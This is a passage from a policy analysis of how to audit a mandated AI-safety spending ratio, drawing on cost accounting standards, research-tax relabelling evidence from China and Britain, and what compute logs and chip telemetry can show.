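Larger contractors must also follow the Cost Accounting Standards in *Part 9904* of the federal procurement rules. These standards allocate a cost according to its "beneficial or causal relationship" to the work charged for it. Benefit and cause usually lead to the same allocation, but not for a joint training run, which the safety teams benefit from but didn't cause. A safety law that copied the phrase would let a developer pick whichever gave the larger safety charge. It would be better to require a causal relationship, at least for costs as large as a training run.

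The government has been rewriting its procurement rules since 2025. Schwabe's *Part 31* (2025) compares the old and new texts of section 31.201-4 and shows that the new one drops the words "Subject to the foregoing". Relative benefit is now one of four alternatives rather than a condition on the other three. Read literally, the new text would let a contractor charge a contract for something the whole business needs without showing that the contract benefits in proportion. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since section 31.203 still requires companies to divide overheads according to benefit. But a safety law should copy the older wording, because a company needs almost everything it buys in order to operate.

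DoD's *Class Deviation* told defence contracting officers to use the new text from 1 February 2026. The government began turning the wider overhaul into formal rules in June, when the White House budget office (OMB, 2026) announced the first proposals and said two more packages would follow.

The Cost Accounting Standards Board has also rescinded four of its standards. Crowell & Moring's *CAS Board Publishes Final Rule Rescinding CAS 404, 408, 409, and 411* reports that the board judged that ordinary accounting rules could mostly do the same job. Standard 409 covered depreciation, so the standards now offer less help with the cost of chips. Standards 402 and 418, the two most useful for a safety ratio, were not rescinded. According to Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026), a contractor now comes under modified coverage at $35m of covered contracts in an accounting period and full coverage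 at $100m. Standard 402 applies at both levels, and 418 only under full coverage.

### Treating like costs alike

Standard 402 requires a company to treat all costs incurred for the same purpose in similar circumstances either as direct costs or as shared costs. Otherwise, the company could charge a contract directly for its own travel and then charge that contract again for a share of the travel on other contracts.

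Suppose $10m of the example developer's $100m in shared costs goes on recruiters, including $3m for hiring safety researchers. The developer allocates shared costs in proportion to staff costs, and safety accounts for 20% of those. If it leaves all the recruiters in the shared pool, safety's charge is $20m. If it charges every recruiter to the team they hire for, safety's charge is $3m plus 20% of the remaining $90m, or $21m. If it charges only the safety recruiters directly, safety's charge is $3m plus 20% of $97m, or $22.4m, but Standard 402 would rule out this method.

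The standard allows exceptions when the purposes differ. In one of its examples, a contractor has ten firefighters for its whole plant and needs three more to guard highly flammable materials for one contract. It can charge that contract for the three and for a share of the ten, but only if its disclosed accounting practices already treat the two groups as serving different purposes. An AI developer could similarly count the cost of guards at a sealed laboratory for biological tests as safety spending, along with a share of the cost of its ordinary guards.

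A contractor has to disclose in advance how it distinguishes direct costs from shared ones, and amend the disclosure if it changes its practice. A safety regulator could require the same disclosure before the reporting year begins, so that a developer couldn't choose its method after seeing which one got it to 25%.

### Dividing the example developer's overheads

An allocation base is the measure a company uses to divide a shared cost. If half of evaluations count as safety, the developer's direct safety spending is $115m, of which $75m is compute and $40m is staff.

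| Allocation base | Calculation ($m) | Shared costs charged to safety ($m) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | 100 × 115 ÷ 900 | 12.8 | 12.8% |
| Compute | 100 × 75 ÷ 700 | 10.7 | 12.6% |
| Staff cost | 100 × 40 ÷ 200 | 20.0 | 13.5% |

The choice of method for dividing staff time and overheads changes the result by about one percentage point, whereas changing the definition of safety moved it from 4.5% to 31%. A regulator with limited time should therefore spend most of it on the definition.

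Standard 418 requires each pool of shared costs to be homogeneous, so the whole $100m could not be divided on any of these bases without first checking that it qualifies. A pool is homogeneous if its costs relate to the company's activities in much the same way, or if dividing them separately would make no material difference. For a pool that includes a lot of management cost, the usual base is labour hours or labour cost. If buildings and equipment dominate the pool, machine-hours are acceptable. For other pools, the order of preference is a measure of the resources each activity consumes, then a measure of output, then a substitute measure that varies with the service received.

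Suppose the $100m consists of $40m for offices, $30m for management and $30m for security, which mostly protects models and computing clusters. Allocating offices and management in proportion to staff cost, and security in proportion to compute, gives safety $17.2m, for a share of 13.2%. Using separate bases is more defensible than using one for everything, but it hardly changes the answer.

The contents of the base can matter as much as the choice of base. FAR 31.203 forbids a contractor to "fragment" an accepted base by removing individual items. Without that rule, the developer could argue that its $200m training run is unusual and remove it from the compute base. That would raise safety's share of the compute base from 10.7% to 15%, and the developer's safety share from 12.6% to 13%.

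A regulator could also leave shared costs out of both safety spending and the total. The safety share would then be $115m out of $900m, or 12.8%, the same as when shared costs are divided in proportion to direct costs. Leaving them out would avoid many arguments about how to divide them, but under either method a developer could raise its share by moving capability costs into the shared pool. If it reclassified $50m of capability managers' costs as general management, its share would rise to 13.5%. Standard 402 helps limit this, because the developer would have to move the costs of safety teams' managers into the pool as well.

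A large technology group also has head-office costs to divide. Standard 403, as published on eCFR, requires a group to charge these costs directly to its divisions as far as practical, and to divide the rest according to which divisions benefit from them or cause them. Google's legal department might do a great deal for its advertising business and little for its AI researchers, so dividing the department's costs by revenue or headcount could be badly wrong.

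### Recording a divided week

All of this assumes that the safety staff, who cost $40m, spend all their time on safety. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year and spends three days a week testing models for deception and two improving a coding product, $300,000 of that should count as safety spending.

Researchers who use timesheets record their hours against project codes every day or week. Standard 418 includes an example of engineers who do this, and allows their pay to be charged directly using those records. Timesheets can be quite accurate if people fill them in promptly, but researchers tend to dislike them, and time spent on an idea that serves two projects can be hard to assign to either one.

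With periodic certification, the researcher or a supervisor confirms every few months that a percentage split is about right. This takes much less effort but relies on memory, and people are tempted to sign whatever figure is already on the form. With payroll percentages, the company fixes the split when it assigns someone to a team. A researcher on the safety team then counts as 100% safety, and the developer claims the full $500,000. This split is a budget, and it becomes evidence of work only if someone checks it afterwards.

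There is little direct evidence on how accurately people divide their time between projects, but there is better evidence on how accurately they estimate their total hours. *The Overestimated Workweek Revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) compared Americans' estimates of their working week with diaries of a single day. People typically overestimated by 5–10%, and those who claimed very long weeks overestimated the most. This is a reason to prefer records made at the time, though someone who exaggerates every activity by the same proportion would still report the right percentages.

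The federal rule for universities, 2 CFR 200.430, allows a good deal of imprecision because teaching, research and administration are often too mixed up to separate exactly. It requires salary charges to be based on records that accurately reflect the work and cover everything the university pays the person to do, so nobody can be charged 60% to one grant and 60% to another. The records can use percentages rather than hours. Universities can charge grants from budget estimates at first, but must later compare the estimates with the actual work and correct any significant difference. An older version of the rule described specific certification systems, which the government replaced with general standards in 2013, partly because universities complained about the paperwork.

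Certification has failed in fairly ordinary ways. In 2008 Yale paid $7.6m to settle federal allegations that some researchers had charged all of their summer effort to federal grants while spending significant time on unrelated work. The government also alleged that researchers had moved costs onto grants that were about to expire with money left over, so the settlement wasn't only for mischarged time. Nor does a settlement prove the allegations. But one would expect the same pattern at an AI developer that still had part of its safety minimum to fill in December.

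Small random errors in dividing staff time would not matter much to the developer's ratio, but a consistent bias would. If its safety staff really spend 80% of their time on safety, the direct staff cost that counts as safety spending falls from $40m to $32m. If overheads are allocated in proportion to staff cost, safety also loses $4m of overheads, and the ratio falls from 13.5% to 12.3%. Most choices between allocation bases change the ratio by less than this.

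A reasonable rule would require weekly records only from people who divide their time between safety and other work, and a quarterly certification from people who work entirely on safety. FAR 31.201-2 makes the contractor responsible for keeping adequate records, and lets the contracting officer disallow a cost that lacks them. Defence auditors also make unannounced visits to ask employees what they are working on, and compare the answers with their timesheets. Auditors of safety spending could do the same at little cost, and companies would find these visits much harder to prepare for than a request for last year's forms.

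### Stanford's overheads

In the best-known dispute over research overheads, the sums that critics first mentioned had very little to do with the sum that changed hands.

Universities charge the government for the direct cost of research, then add a percentage for overheads such as libraries, buildings and administration. Stanford's rate reached 74% in 1990, so $100 of direct costs could bring in another $74. Paul Biddle, the Navy's representative at Stanford, alleged that the university had overcharged the government by as much as $200m during the 1980s. He objected in particular to many written agreements in which earlier Navy officials had accepted Stanford's methods for dividing certain costs. He thought they had done so without enough evidence.

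The furniture charges got more public attention. At a congressional hearing in March 1991, John Dingell's subcommittee asked about flowers, an antique commode and a cedar-lined closet at the house of Stanford's president, Donald Kennedy, and about depreciation on a yacht that belonged to the sailing programme. Stanford said the yacht charge was an accounting error, and withdrew various charges. The government cancelled the agreements and cut the overhead rate to 55.5%. Kennedy announced his resignation that summer.

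In 1994 Stanford paid $1.2m, or 0.6% of the $200m, to settle the claims for 1981 to 1992. The Navy said it had no claim that the university had committed fraud or other wrongdoing.

The settlement is good evidence against fraud but weaker evidence that the costs were fairly divided. Government officials had signed the agreements, so it would have been hard to recover money under them even if they were too generous. The lower rate mattered far more than the settlement, costing Stanford $18.5m for every $100m of research spending it applied to.

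In 1991 the government limited universities' charges for administration to 26% of most direct research costs, and listed more expenses that they couldn't charge at all. It later said universities should normally treat clerical and administrative salaries as overhead, which made it harder to escape the limit by charging those salaries directly. DoD notes that its contracts with universities have been exempt from the limit since 30 November 1993, because the government didn't impose the same limit on other organisations doing similar work.

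A safety law could use a similar limit. If shared costs could add at most 10% to direct safety spending, the example developer could claim no more than $11.5m of them, which would bring its share to at most 12.65%. The 10% figure would be arbitrary, but it would leave less to dispute.

Stanford's experience is also a warning about advance agreements, which otherwise look attractive for disputed categories of safety work. The revised FAR requires these agreements to be in writing and to state how long they last, and the government's auditors must receive copies. Officials can't use them to allow anything the rules forbid. A safety regulator should probably also publish any such agreements it makes.

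### Rogerson's argument

The economist William Rogerson described in *Overhead Allocation and Incentives for Cost Minimization in Defense Procurement* (1992) how a contractor can move overhead onto government work without falsifying anything. If the contractor divides overhead in proportion to labour cost, it can do this by using more labour on that work.

Suppose a contractor has $100m of direct labour and $150m of overhead, and half the labour is on contracts that reimburse its costs. Each dollar of labour carries $1.50 of overhead. If the contractor adds a dollar of labour to the government work, that work's share of the overhead rises slightly. In general, the bill goes up by

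1 + r(1 − s)

where r is overhead per dollar of labour and s is the government's share of the labour. Here that is 1 + 1.5 × 0.5, or $1.75. The extra 75 cents is overhead that the commercial work would otherwise have had to cover. The contractor therefore comes out ahead even if the new worker achieves nothing.

The incentive is reversed on commercial work, where each dollar of labour shifts 75 cents of overhead away from the government contracts. The contractor therefore has reason to use machines or outside suppliers instead of its own labour. The effect is weaker when a contract's price depends only partly on its cost, and it disappears if price is equally sensitive to cost across all the company's work.

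The logic seems sound, but the evidence is mixed. In *The Relation between Cost Shifting and Segment Profitability in the Defense-Contracting Industry* (2002), McGowan and Vendrzyk examined whether cost shifting could explain large contractors' unusually high profits on government work, and concluded that it probably didn't. Profits are an indirect test, though, because they also depend on competition and bargaining, and a contractor could waste labour without becoming unusually profitable.

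Hospitals provide stronger evidence that organisations respond to this kind of incentive. In 1983 Medicare, the US health programme for older people, began paying fixed amounts for inpatients while still reimbursing costs for outpatients. Eldenburg and Kallapur (1997), in *Changes in Hospital Service Mix and Cost Allocations in Response to Changes in Medicare Reimbursement Schemes*, found that hospitals in Washington State shifted both their mix of patients and their overhead towards outpatient care. However, the study provides little evidence about whether anyone hires unnecessary workers to attract overhead.

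### Credit for every person on a safety team

If the example developer allocates its $100m of shared costs in proportion to its $200m of staff costs, each dollar of pay carries 50 cents of overhead. The table shows how much its reported safety spending rises when it moves one dollar from capability work to safety.

| Allocation base | Moving $1 of staff | Moving $1 of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cost | $1.50 | $1.00 |
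| Compute | $1.00 | $1.14 |
| Direct cost | $1.11 | $1.11 |

If overheads are divided by staff cost, a developer short of its minimum would get closer to it by giving its safety teams people rather than chips, even if the teams badly needed chips. Hiring someone new adds about $1.40 to counted safety spending for each dollar of pay. This is slightly less than moving an existing employee to safety would add, because a new hire also spreads the overhead over a larger staff. Dividing overheads by direct cost favours neither people nor chips, which seems a good enough reason to make it the default, even though a closer match for each pool would fit standard 418 better.

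The comparison with defence contractors is imperfect, because a contractor gets cash for each cost it shifts, while an AI developer gets nothing for exceeding its minimum and still has to pay the people it hires. The developer therefore has little reason to employ idle safety researchers, but reclassifying existing staff as safety staff on paper costs it almost nothing.

To get from 13.5% to 25% this way, the developer would have to move about $77m of staff costs into safety. At $500,000 each, that is roughly 153 people, or nearly half of the staff who now work on something else. They could keep their desks, projects and managers if the law counted staff by team. Under a law that counted recorded time, each of them would have to report a week of safety work they hadn't done, and any of them could tell an auditor that the record was false.

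## Relabelling and the evidence of how common it is

Relabelling means reporting unchanged work under a category that a rule rewards. If the example developer counts half of its evaluation spending and none of its shared costs as safety, it spends $115m on safety, or 11.5%, and needs $135m more to reach 25%. It could make up the difference by relabelling 84% of its $160m RLHF budget as safety.

Complying by changing the work would be far more expensive than relabelling. The developer would have to either move $135m, 23% of its capability spending, into safety work or add $180m of new safety spending.

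Of the $135m, $32m would rightly count as safety spending, because it went on dedicated safety data and training in the earlier split of RLHF by its training data. The developer could report the other $103m as safety only by relabelling it.

### Telling relabelling from other behaviour

| Behaviour | What changes | Effect on the reported safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Only the category | Rises |
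| Real reallocation | People or chips move to safety work | Rises |
| Honest disagreement | Nothing, because the company has always classed the work as safety | Stays above the regulator's figure |
| Fraud | The company invents work or knowingly misdescribes it | Rises |
| Substitution | Cheap work that qualifies replaces better safety work | Stays the same |

Relabelling and fraud overlap in practice. A developer that knowingly misreports a product team's work as research on deception is doing both. But a company could sincerely count all its spending on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as safety spending, because RLHF began as a safety technique.

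Timing is a useful clue to sincerity. A company that has classed RLHF as safety since 2023, and gives the same reasons every year, is probably sincere, whereas one that reclassified it as safety in the year the minimum took effect probably isn't. Some of that change could still be a correction, because a new reporting rule may lead a company to notice real safety work it had never counted.

Substitution is the hardest to detect because all the money is still spent on safety work. A developer could replace a slow interpretability project with cheap repeat experiments, and its ratio would stay the same. Safetywashing, in Ren and colleagues' sense, is different because a company can do it in a research paper without changing its accounts.

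### China's minimum ratios of research to sales

The best evidence on relabelling under a minimum ratio comes from a Chinese tax scheme called InnoCom. Firms that spent a large enough share of their sales revenue on research could qualify as high-tech enterprises and pay a lower rate of corporate income tax. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011 and survey data for 2006 and 2007.

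| Period | Annual sales (yuan) | Minimum research share | Normal tax rate | Rate for qualifying firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2008 | Any | 5% | 33% | 15% |
| From 2008 | Under 50m | 6% | 25% | 15% |
| From 2008 | 50m to 200m | 4% | 25% | 15% |
| From 2008 | Over 200m | 3% | 25% | 15% |

The lower rate applied to all of a firm's profit, so a small increase in research spending could save it a lot of tax. Suppose a firm had sales of 1,000m yuan, profit of 100m and a research share of 2.5%. Another 5m yuan of research would take it to 3% and save it about 10m yuan a year in tax. Economists call a jump like this a notch. A 25% safety minimum with a fixed fine would also create one, because a developer at 24.9% would pay the whole fine.

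The scheme also required at least 60% of a firm's sales to come from high-tech products and 30% of its workers to have college degrees. Firms had to apply and go through a special audit.

Chen and colleagues first looked at how many firms reported each research share. The 2011 data had clear spikes at 3%, 4% and 6%, each only among firms of the size to which that threshold applied. Before the reform, the only spike was at 5%. Large foreign-owned firms, which already had low tax rates before 2008, didn't cluster at any threshold then. They began clustering at 3% once the reform took away their special rates.

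This pattern is called bunching. To estimate how much the scheme had raised reported research, the team fitted a smooth curve to the firms well away from each threshold and used it to predict what firms near the threshold would have reported without the scheme. Among firms near a threshold in 2011, large firms reported about 25% more research than predicted, medium firms 17% more and small firms 10% more.

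Bunching shows that firms responded to the tax cut, but not whether they did more research or relabelled other spending. A firm that really did more research would also have reason to stop just above the threshold.

Chinese accounting rules made it possible to separate the two responses because they class research as an administrative expense, alongside items such as office salaries, travel and equipment. A firm that renames some of its travel costs as research therefore reports more research and less of the other administrative expenses. Chen and colleagues found that these other expenses fell at each threshold, by 0.8% of sales among large firms, 1.3% among medium firms and 1.4% among small ones. For large firms, the drop equalled about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify.

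They also checked for other explanations and found no drop at the thresholds for firms of a different size, and no sign that firms had manipulated their sales figures or other kinds of cost. Inventing purchases would have been difficult, because the tax authority also held invoices from the firms' business partners.

### How much of the Chinese research was relabelled

The size of the drop can't be used directly as an estimate, because the firms that chose to qualify differed from those that didn't. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model:

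1. Each simulated firm has its own productivity, its own cost of expanding research and its own cost of getting certified.
2. The firm decides whether to reach the threshold, and how much to rely on real research and how much on relabelling. Relabelling is cheaper than research but carries an expected penalty.
3. The team adjusted the model until 30,000 simulated firms resembled the real ones in their research shares, their productivity and the drop in other administrative expenses.

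In the model that fitted best, relabelling accounted for 24.2% of the research that participating firms reported. The figure ranged from 4.3% at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth. Firms with the poorest research opportunities relabelled the most.

The 24.2% is a share of all reported research, including what firms would have done anyway, so relabelling's share of the increase must be much higher. A typical participating firm that reports 100 units of research does about 76 units of real research. If its real research rose by 16.4%, as the median firm's did in the model, it would have done about 65 units without the scheme. Its reported research therefore rose by 35 units, of which 24, or roughly two thirds, were relabelled. This calculation is only approximate because it mixes an average with a median, but a government that treated the whole reported increase as real research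 would have badly overestimated the scheme's effect.

The scheme did produce some real research, and the model suggests that penalties limited the relabelling. The expected penalty, for a given amount of reported research, is proportional to

(e^(ηδ) − 1) / η

where δ is the fraction that the firm has relabelled and η, which the team estimated at about 6.8, determines how fast the penalty grows. Relabelling slightly more costs about five times as much at 24% as it does at zero. To report 25%, the example developer would have to relabel $135m of the $250m, or 54%. That is more than nine in ten of the Chinese firms relabelled, and at that point the cost of going further would be 38 times its starting level.

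This is not very reassuring, because the formula describes manufacturers that classified office costs as research, which is hard to defend if an auditor notices. A developer that classifies RLHF as safety spending has a respectable argument, so its risk probably rises much more slowly.

### Doubts about the Chinese estimate

The estimate depends heavily on reading the drop in administrative expenses as relabelling. Some firms may instead have cut office costs to pay for research, or started recording research they had previously missed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. When they assumed that a quarter of the drop reflected real changes, the estimated cost of relabelling rose slightly and the other results hardly changed. They didn't test what would happen if most of the drop reflected real changes, and they had no audits of individual firms to show how much of it did.

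The shape of the smooth curve is another assumption, since nobody can observe how firms would have behaved without the scheme. Blomquist and Newey had criticised the use of bunching to estimate how people respond to income taxes. Partly in response, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis using large foreign firms from before 2008, which had little reason to care about the threshold, as a guide to the curve. The results were similar, and a different formula for the penalty also gave a similar relabelled fraction.

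The model itself covers only large firms, which did more than 80% of the research. That makes it somewhat more relevant to AI developers, though the industries are very different.

A bigger difference is that the Chinese scheme was voluntary, and between 50% and 64% of the large firms that could have responded to it stayed out. An AI developer couldn't opt out of a legal minimum, so the law would also cover companies with few good safety projects to fund. In China, the firms with poor opportunities relabelled most. But a regulator with five companies could examine each one far more closely than Chinese officials could examine thousands.

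Chen and colleagues simulated cutting the special tax rate from 21% to 10% with a 6% threshold. The relabelled share of research rose by almost 10 percentage points, although real research rose as well. By analogy, a larger fine for missing a safety spending minimum would probably increase relabelling as well as safety work, unless the penalty for misreporting rose too.

They then compared the threshold with an ordinary tax credit. They measured the tax revenue lost relative to the real research gained, so a lower score is better. The threshold scored 2.5. A credit scored 0.15 if nobody relabelled, but 4.13 if firms relabelled 24% of their research. They argue that a threshold can do better when relabelling is common because officials can concentrate on the firms that apply, whereas a credit spreads audits across everyone who does research. This argument only weakly supports a sharp threshold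 in AI, because audits of just five companies would be concentrated anyway.

### Random checks on British research claims

Britain gives companies tax relief for research, sometimes as cash. HMRC, the tax authority, originally estimated that error and fraud made up 3.6% of the relief for 2020–21, or £336m. After HMRC examined a random sample of claims from small and medium-sized companies, the estimate rose to 16.7%, or £1.13bn, according to ICAEW, an accountants' professional body. TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023) reports that the rate for the scheme aimed at smaller companies rose from 5.5% to 24.4%.

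The increase came from better measurement, since both estimates are for the same year. A safety regulator that checked only the projects it already found suspicious could make the same mistake.

| Year | Error and fraud (£m) | Share of all research relief | Share in schemes for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 1,130 | 16.7% | 24.4% |
| 2021–22 | 1,337 | 17.6% | Over 25% |
| 2022–23 | 759 | 9.9% | 14.7% |
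| 2023–24 | 493 | 6.4% | 11.1% |
| 2024–25 (projection) | 442 | 5.3% | 11.0% |
| 2025–26 (projection) | 475 | 5.3% | 11.0% |

The figures from 2022–23 onwards come from HMRC's 2025–26 accounts. The 2021–22 figure of £1,337m follows from ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2024/2025* (2025), which puts the fall in 2022–23 at about £578m.

The estimates are less precise than they look. The rate for 2023–24 could be anywhere from 3.8% to 11.1%, and HMRC says the fall in the smaller companies' rate that year was not statistically significant. The last two rows are projections from the 2023–24 results. But the smaller companies' rate more than halved between 2020–21 and 2023–24, which seems too large a change to be due to chance.

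It is hard to say how much of this was relabelling, because "error and fraud" also covers mistakes about eligibility or the amount of a cost. In the first set of random checks, about half of the claims broke the rules, but HMRC saw signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of them. The closest evidence of relabelling comes from the checks for 2021–22. *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud* reports that HMRC rejected almost a third of the sampled claims in full because no qualifying research had taken place. Claims prepared with specialist agents' help were slightly worse than the others. In the third set of checks, 109 of the 334 claims HMRC had finished examining were at least partly wrong.

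Before the improvement, HMRC doubled the number of staff working on research claims, set up an anti-abuse unit in July 2022 and sent companies letters encouraging them to get their claims right. In 2023 it began requiring an extra form with details of the company, any agent it had used and its projects. All the claims in the third sample were made after this requirement began. HMRC thinks the form helped, which is plausible, but so much changed at once that nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

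Companies also made fewer claims. HMRC reports that the number from smaller companies fell by 23%, from 71,905 for 2021–22 to 55,325 for 2022–23. *R&D tax credit claims fall 17 per cent as SME claims drop* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the total number of claims fell by a further 17% for 2024–25, although total relief rose by 5% to £8.2bn.

Some of the missing claims may have been legitimate. The Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023) urged HMRC not to harm genuine claims while tackling abuse. Cooper Parry's *HMRC Annual Report 2024-25* says that many valid claimants faced enquiries and many valid claims were withdrawn. Cooper Parry has an interest because it advises companies on such claims, but the complaint is reasonable. A small company might well give up a valid claim to avoid a long enquiry, and the withdrawal would look like successful enforcement.

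*Six in ten firms cut R&D spending after HMRC fraud crackdown* (Ingham, 2026) describes research suggesting that most smaller companies have reduced their R&D since the crackdown. Some may have stopped doing useful work, while others may only have stopped labelling ordinary work as research. An overly strict safety regulator would create a similar risk, because developers might cut useful evaluations that no longer counted towards the required ratio.

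Despite the improvement, error and fraud in research relief remain a serious problem. They are part of the reason the head of the National Audit Office, which audits the British government, has qualified his opinion on HMRC's accounts every year from 2019–20 to 2025–26.

### American evidence

Official audits in the United States provide less evidence about relabelling. TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, has mostly found problems with who received the research credit. TIGTA's *Processes Are Needed to Identify Small Businesses Erroneously Claiming the Research Tax* identified 81 businesses that didn't meet the requirements. TIGTA's *Controls for the Qualified Small Business Payroll Tax Credit Were Updated* (2026) found that ineligible taxpayers were still getting a version of the credit that small businesses can use against payroll tax. A business can be ineligible even if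 its research was real, so these findings don't show relabelling, and a check on eligibility could miss an eligible business that relabelled its office costs.

The court cases described earlier include some very large overclaims, but we can't estimate an error rate from them either, because the IRS chose which companies to challenge. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Keeps Focus on R&D Tax Credit Even as Agency Staff Shrinks* (2026) reports that the credit remains an enforcement priority.

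US health insurance is a closer parallel to a safety minimum, because insurers must meet a compulsory ratio. The Affordable Care Act requires them to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums, depending on the market, on medical claims and improving the quality of care. Those that fall short must pay rebates to customers. Federal examiners found that some insurers had counted overheads such as office space, executives' salaries and marketing as quality improvement. The government also learned that some had paid doctors and hospitals bonuses unrelated to quality, using up surplus premiums that would otherwise have gone back to customers. In 2022 the Department of Health and Human Services ruled that insurers could count only directly related costs as quality improvement, and could count only bonuses tied to documented clinical or quality standards. These findings are examples of relabelling under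 a compulsory ratio and don't establish how common it is.

### Detecting relabelling at five companies

Bunching would be almost useless as evidence of relabelling if the law covered only five companies. All five could report between 25% and 26% because they had relabelled other spending, or because they had budgeted to meet the minimum. A regulator could look for a similar pattern inside each company, such as a rush of projects reclassified as safety in December.

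A fall in another category would be more useful because it can show up in a single company's accounts. If the example developer relabelled $135m of RLHF, its reported RLHF spending would drop from $160m to $25m. But real reallocation also makes one category fall and another rise, so the auditor would have to check whether the staff and chips had moved to different work, which compute records can help show.

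Budget growth can hide the fall in other direct spending. Suppose the developer drew the relabelled money from across its other direct spending, which comes to $785m, and its budget grew by 21% in the same year. It would have to relabel about $163m. Its other direct spending would still be about $787m, but would fall from 78.5% to 65% of the budget. Regulators should therefore compare shares as well as dollars, and they would need detailed accounts from before the law took effect.

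Renamed teams should be easy to spot at five companies. An auditor could compare organisation charts from before and after the law and ask why a "model quality" team had become an "alignment quality" team with the same manager, goals and code. A new name doesn't prove relabelling, because the team's work may have changed too, but the auditor would know whom to interview.

Retrospective claims, like the poultry company's, are also a good warning sign of relabelling. Accounting Today notes that the IRS now requires specific information before it treats a research claim on an amended return as valid. A safety regulator could require companies to classify projects when they begin, and automatically review any later reclassified as safety. This would work even with one company, provided that staff couldn't change the original dates.

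Whistleblowers may be the most valuable source of evidence for a law that covers so few companies. If each person costs $500,000, about 80 people work on the example developer's RLHF, and many of them would notice if most of their work was relabelled as safety research. But some would sincerely think that it was safety research, and others might own shares in the company or fear for their jobs. Legal protection helps only with the fear of losing a job.

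Random checks would still work if the regulator sampled projects instead of companies. If a developer reported 200 safety projects and had relabelled 10% of them, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one relabelled project. The sample should include a larger share of the expensive projects, as HMRC's does, because one relabelled training run could matter more than 20 small experiments. Sampling is best at finding relabelling scattered through many small projects. An auditor would notice a $135m block of RLHF without sampling, and the argument would be over whether the law allowed the company to count it as safety spending.

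## What compute records can prove

Compute accounts for $700m of the example developer's $1,000m budget, so most large attempts at relabelling would involve chips. Computer clusters already record in detail what their chips do, and an auditor can compare these records with the company's reported figures. The records are good evidence that a computation happened and weaker evidence of what kind it was. On their own, they provide almost no evidence of whether its purpose was safety.

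### From one job to a monthly report

A job is a task that someone asks a cluster to run, and a scheduler is the program that decides when and on which chips to run it. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes the records of two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had 4,704 AI chips between them in 2023. The job logs listed each job's submission, start and end times, the chips and memory it requested, its working directory, and whether it finished, failed or was cancelled. Other systems recorded chip activity, network use and power every 15 seconds.

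Suppose a researcher at the example developer wants to test whether a model deceives its users:

1. The researcher asks for 32 chips and attaches the team's project code to the request.
2. The scheduler puts the job in a queue, starts it when 32 chips are free, and records which ones it used.
3. While the job runs, monitoring software records how busy and how hot each chip is, and how much power it draws.
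4. The job ends after ten hours, so it has used 320 chip-hours.
5. Reporting software looks up the project code in a table, finds that it belongs to risk mitigation, and adds 320 chip-hours to that line of the monthly report that SB 27 would require.

Only the table in the last step involves a judgement about safety. If a manager edited it to count a product team's code as risk mitigation, the safety total would rise without any change to the job log. An auditor should ask for every version of the table, with dates.

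Chip-hours measure how long a job held its chips, even if it hardly used them. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) calculates them this way for an 800-chip Japanese cluster that a single medical AI project was using. The median job on 17 to 32 machines kept its chips 98.4% busy, but the median job on one machine kept them only 23.4% busy. Small jobs often prepare data or evaluate models, and their chips spend much of the time waiting for ordinary processors or storage. A safety team's chips could therefore look underused even if nobody had inflated the figures. A fairer check would compare them with similar jobs run by capability teams.

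An auditor can't ignore unfinished jobs either. Cancelled jobs used 73.5% of chip time on the Japanese cluster, largely because people set training runs to last longer than necessary and cancelled them once the model stopped improving.

A small share of jobs uses most of the chip time, which makes auditing easier. On one of the Shanghai clusters, pretraining accounted for 3.2% of jobs and 94.0% of chip time, while evaluations accounted for 92.9% of jobs and 0.8% of chip time. That cluster ran about 20,000 jobs on AI chips in six months, so an auditor could cover 94% of the chip time by examining the roughly 640 pretraining jobs. A company with a cluster like this couldn't reach 25% by relabelling small jobs, because everything except pretraining used only 6% of the chip time. Current developers do much more reinforcement learning than the laboratory did in 2023, so their chip time is probably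 less concentrated.

### Whether the computation happened

Inventing a job convincingly is hard because several records have to match. The false entry would need chips that no other job was using at the time, and plausible power and temperature readings. The Shanghai chips drew about 60 watts when idle and 400 or more at full load, so a job that reserved chips and left them idle would be easy to spot.

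Network records are less useful for this. The Japanese cluster's switches counted all the traffic passing through them, and Konishi and colleagues couldn't attribute it to individual jobs.

The company controls all of these systems, so it could in principle alter their logs together. An auditor could make that much harder by copying the logs every day and storing the copies where the company can't change them. But a company would probably find it easier to run a real job that achieved nothing, which the logs would record accurately, than to falsify logs.

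### Telling training from inference

Most research on classifying computation tries to distinguish training, which changes a model's weights, from inference, which only runs the model. Telling them apart could expose a training run that a company had booked as an evaluation or as serving customers.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They took these readings every second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, then used them to build a classifier to recognise ML training. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time.

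They also spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and improving the classifier in response. Its average accuracy on a kind of disguise it hadn't seen was 95.2%, excluding disguises designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked. For those, it detected 43–87% of the training. It detected at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, which is encouraging because developers train large models on thousands of chips.

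Even a low rate of false alarms could matter to a compute ratio. The classifier misclassified other work as training 3.1% of the time. If a company used 70% of its compute to serve customers, as AI Futures Project suggests, that error rate would wrongly label more than 2% of all its compute as training. That is over two fifths of the 5% that the company could use for capabilities, so an auditor would have to investigate the alarms rather than just add them up.

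The classifier also relies on accurate readings from the chips. A cloud company could use it to monitor a customer, but a developer that runs its own chips could send false readings unless the hardware prevented this.

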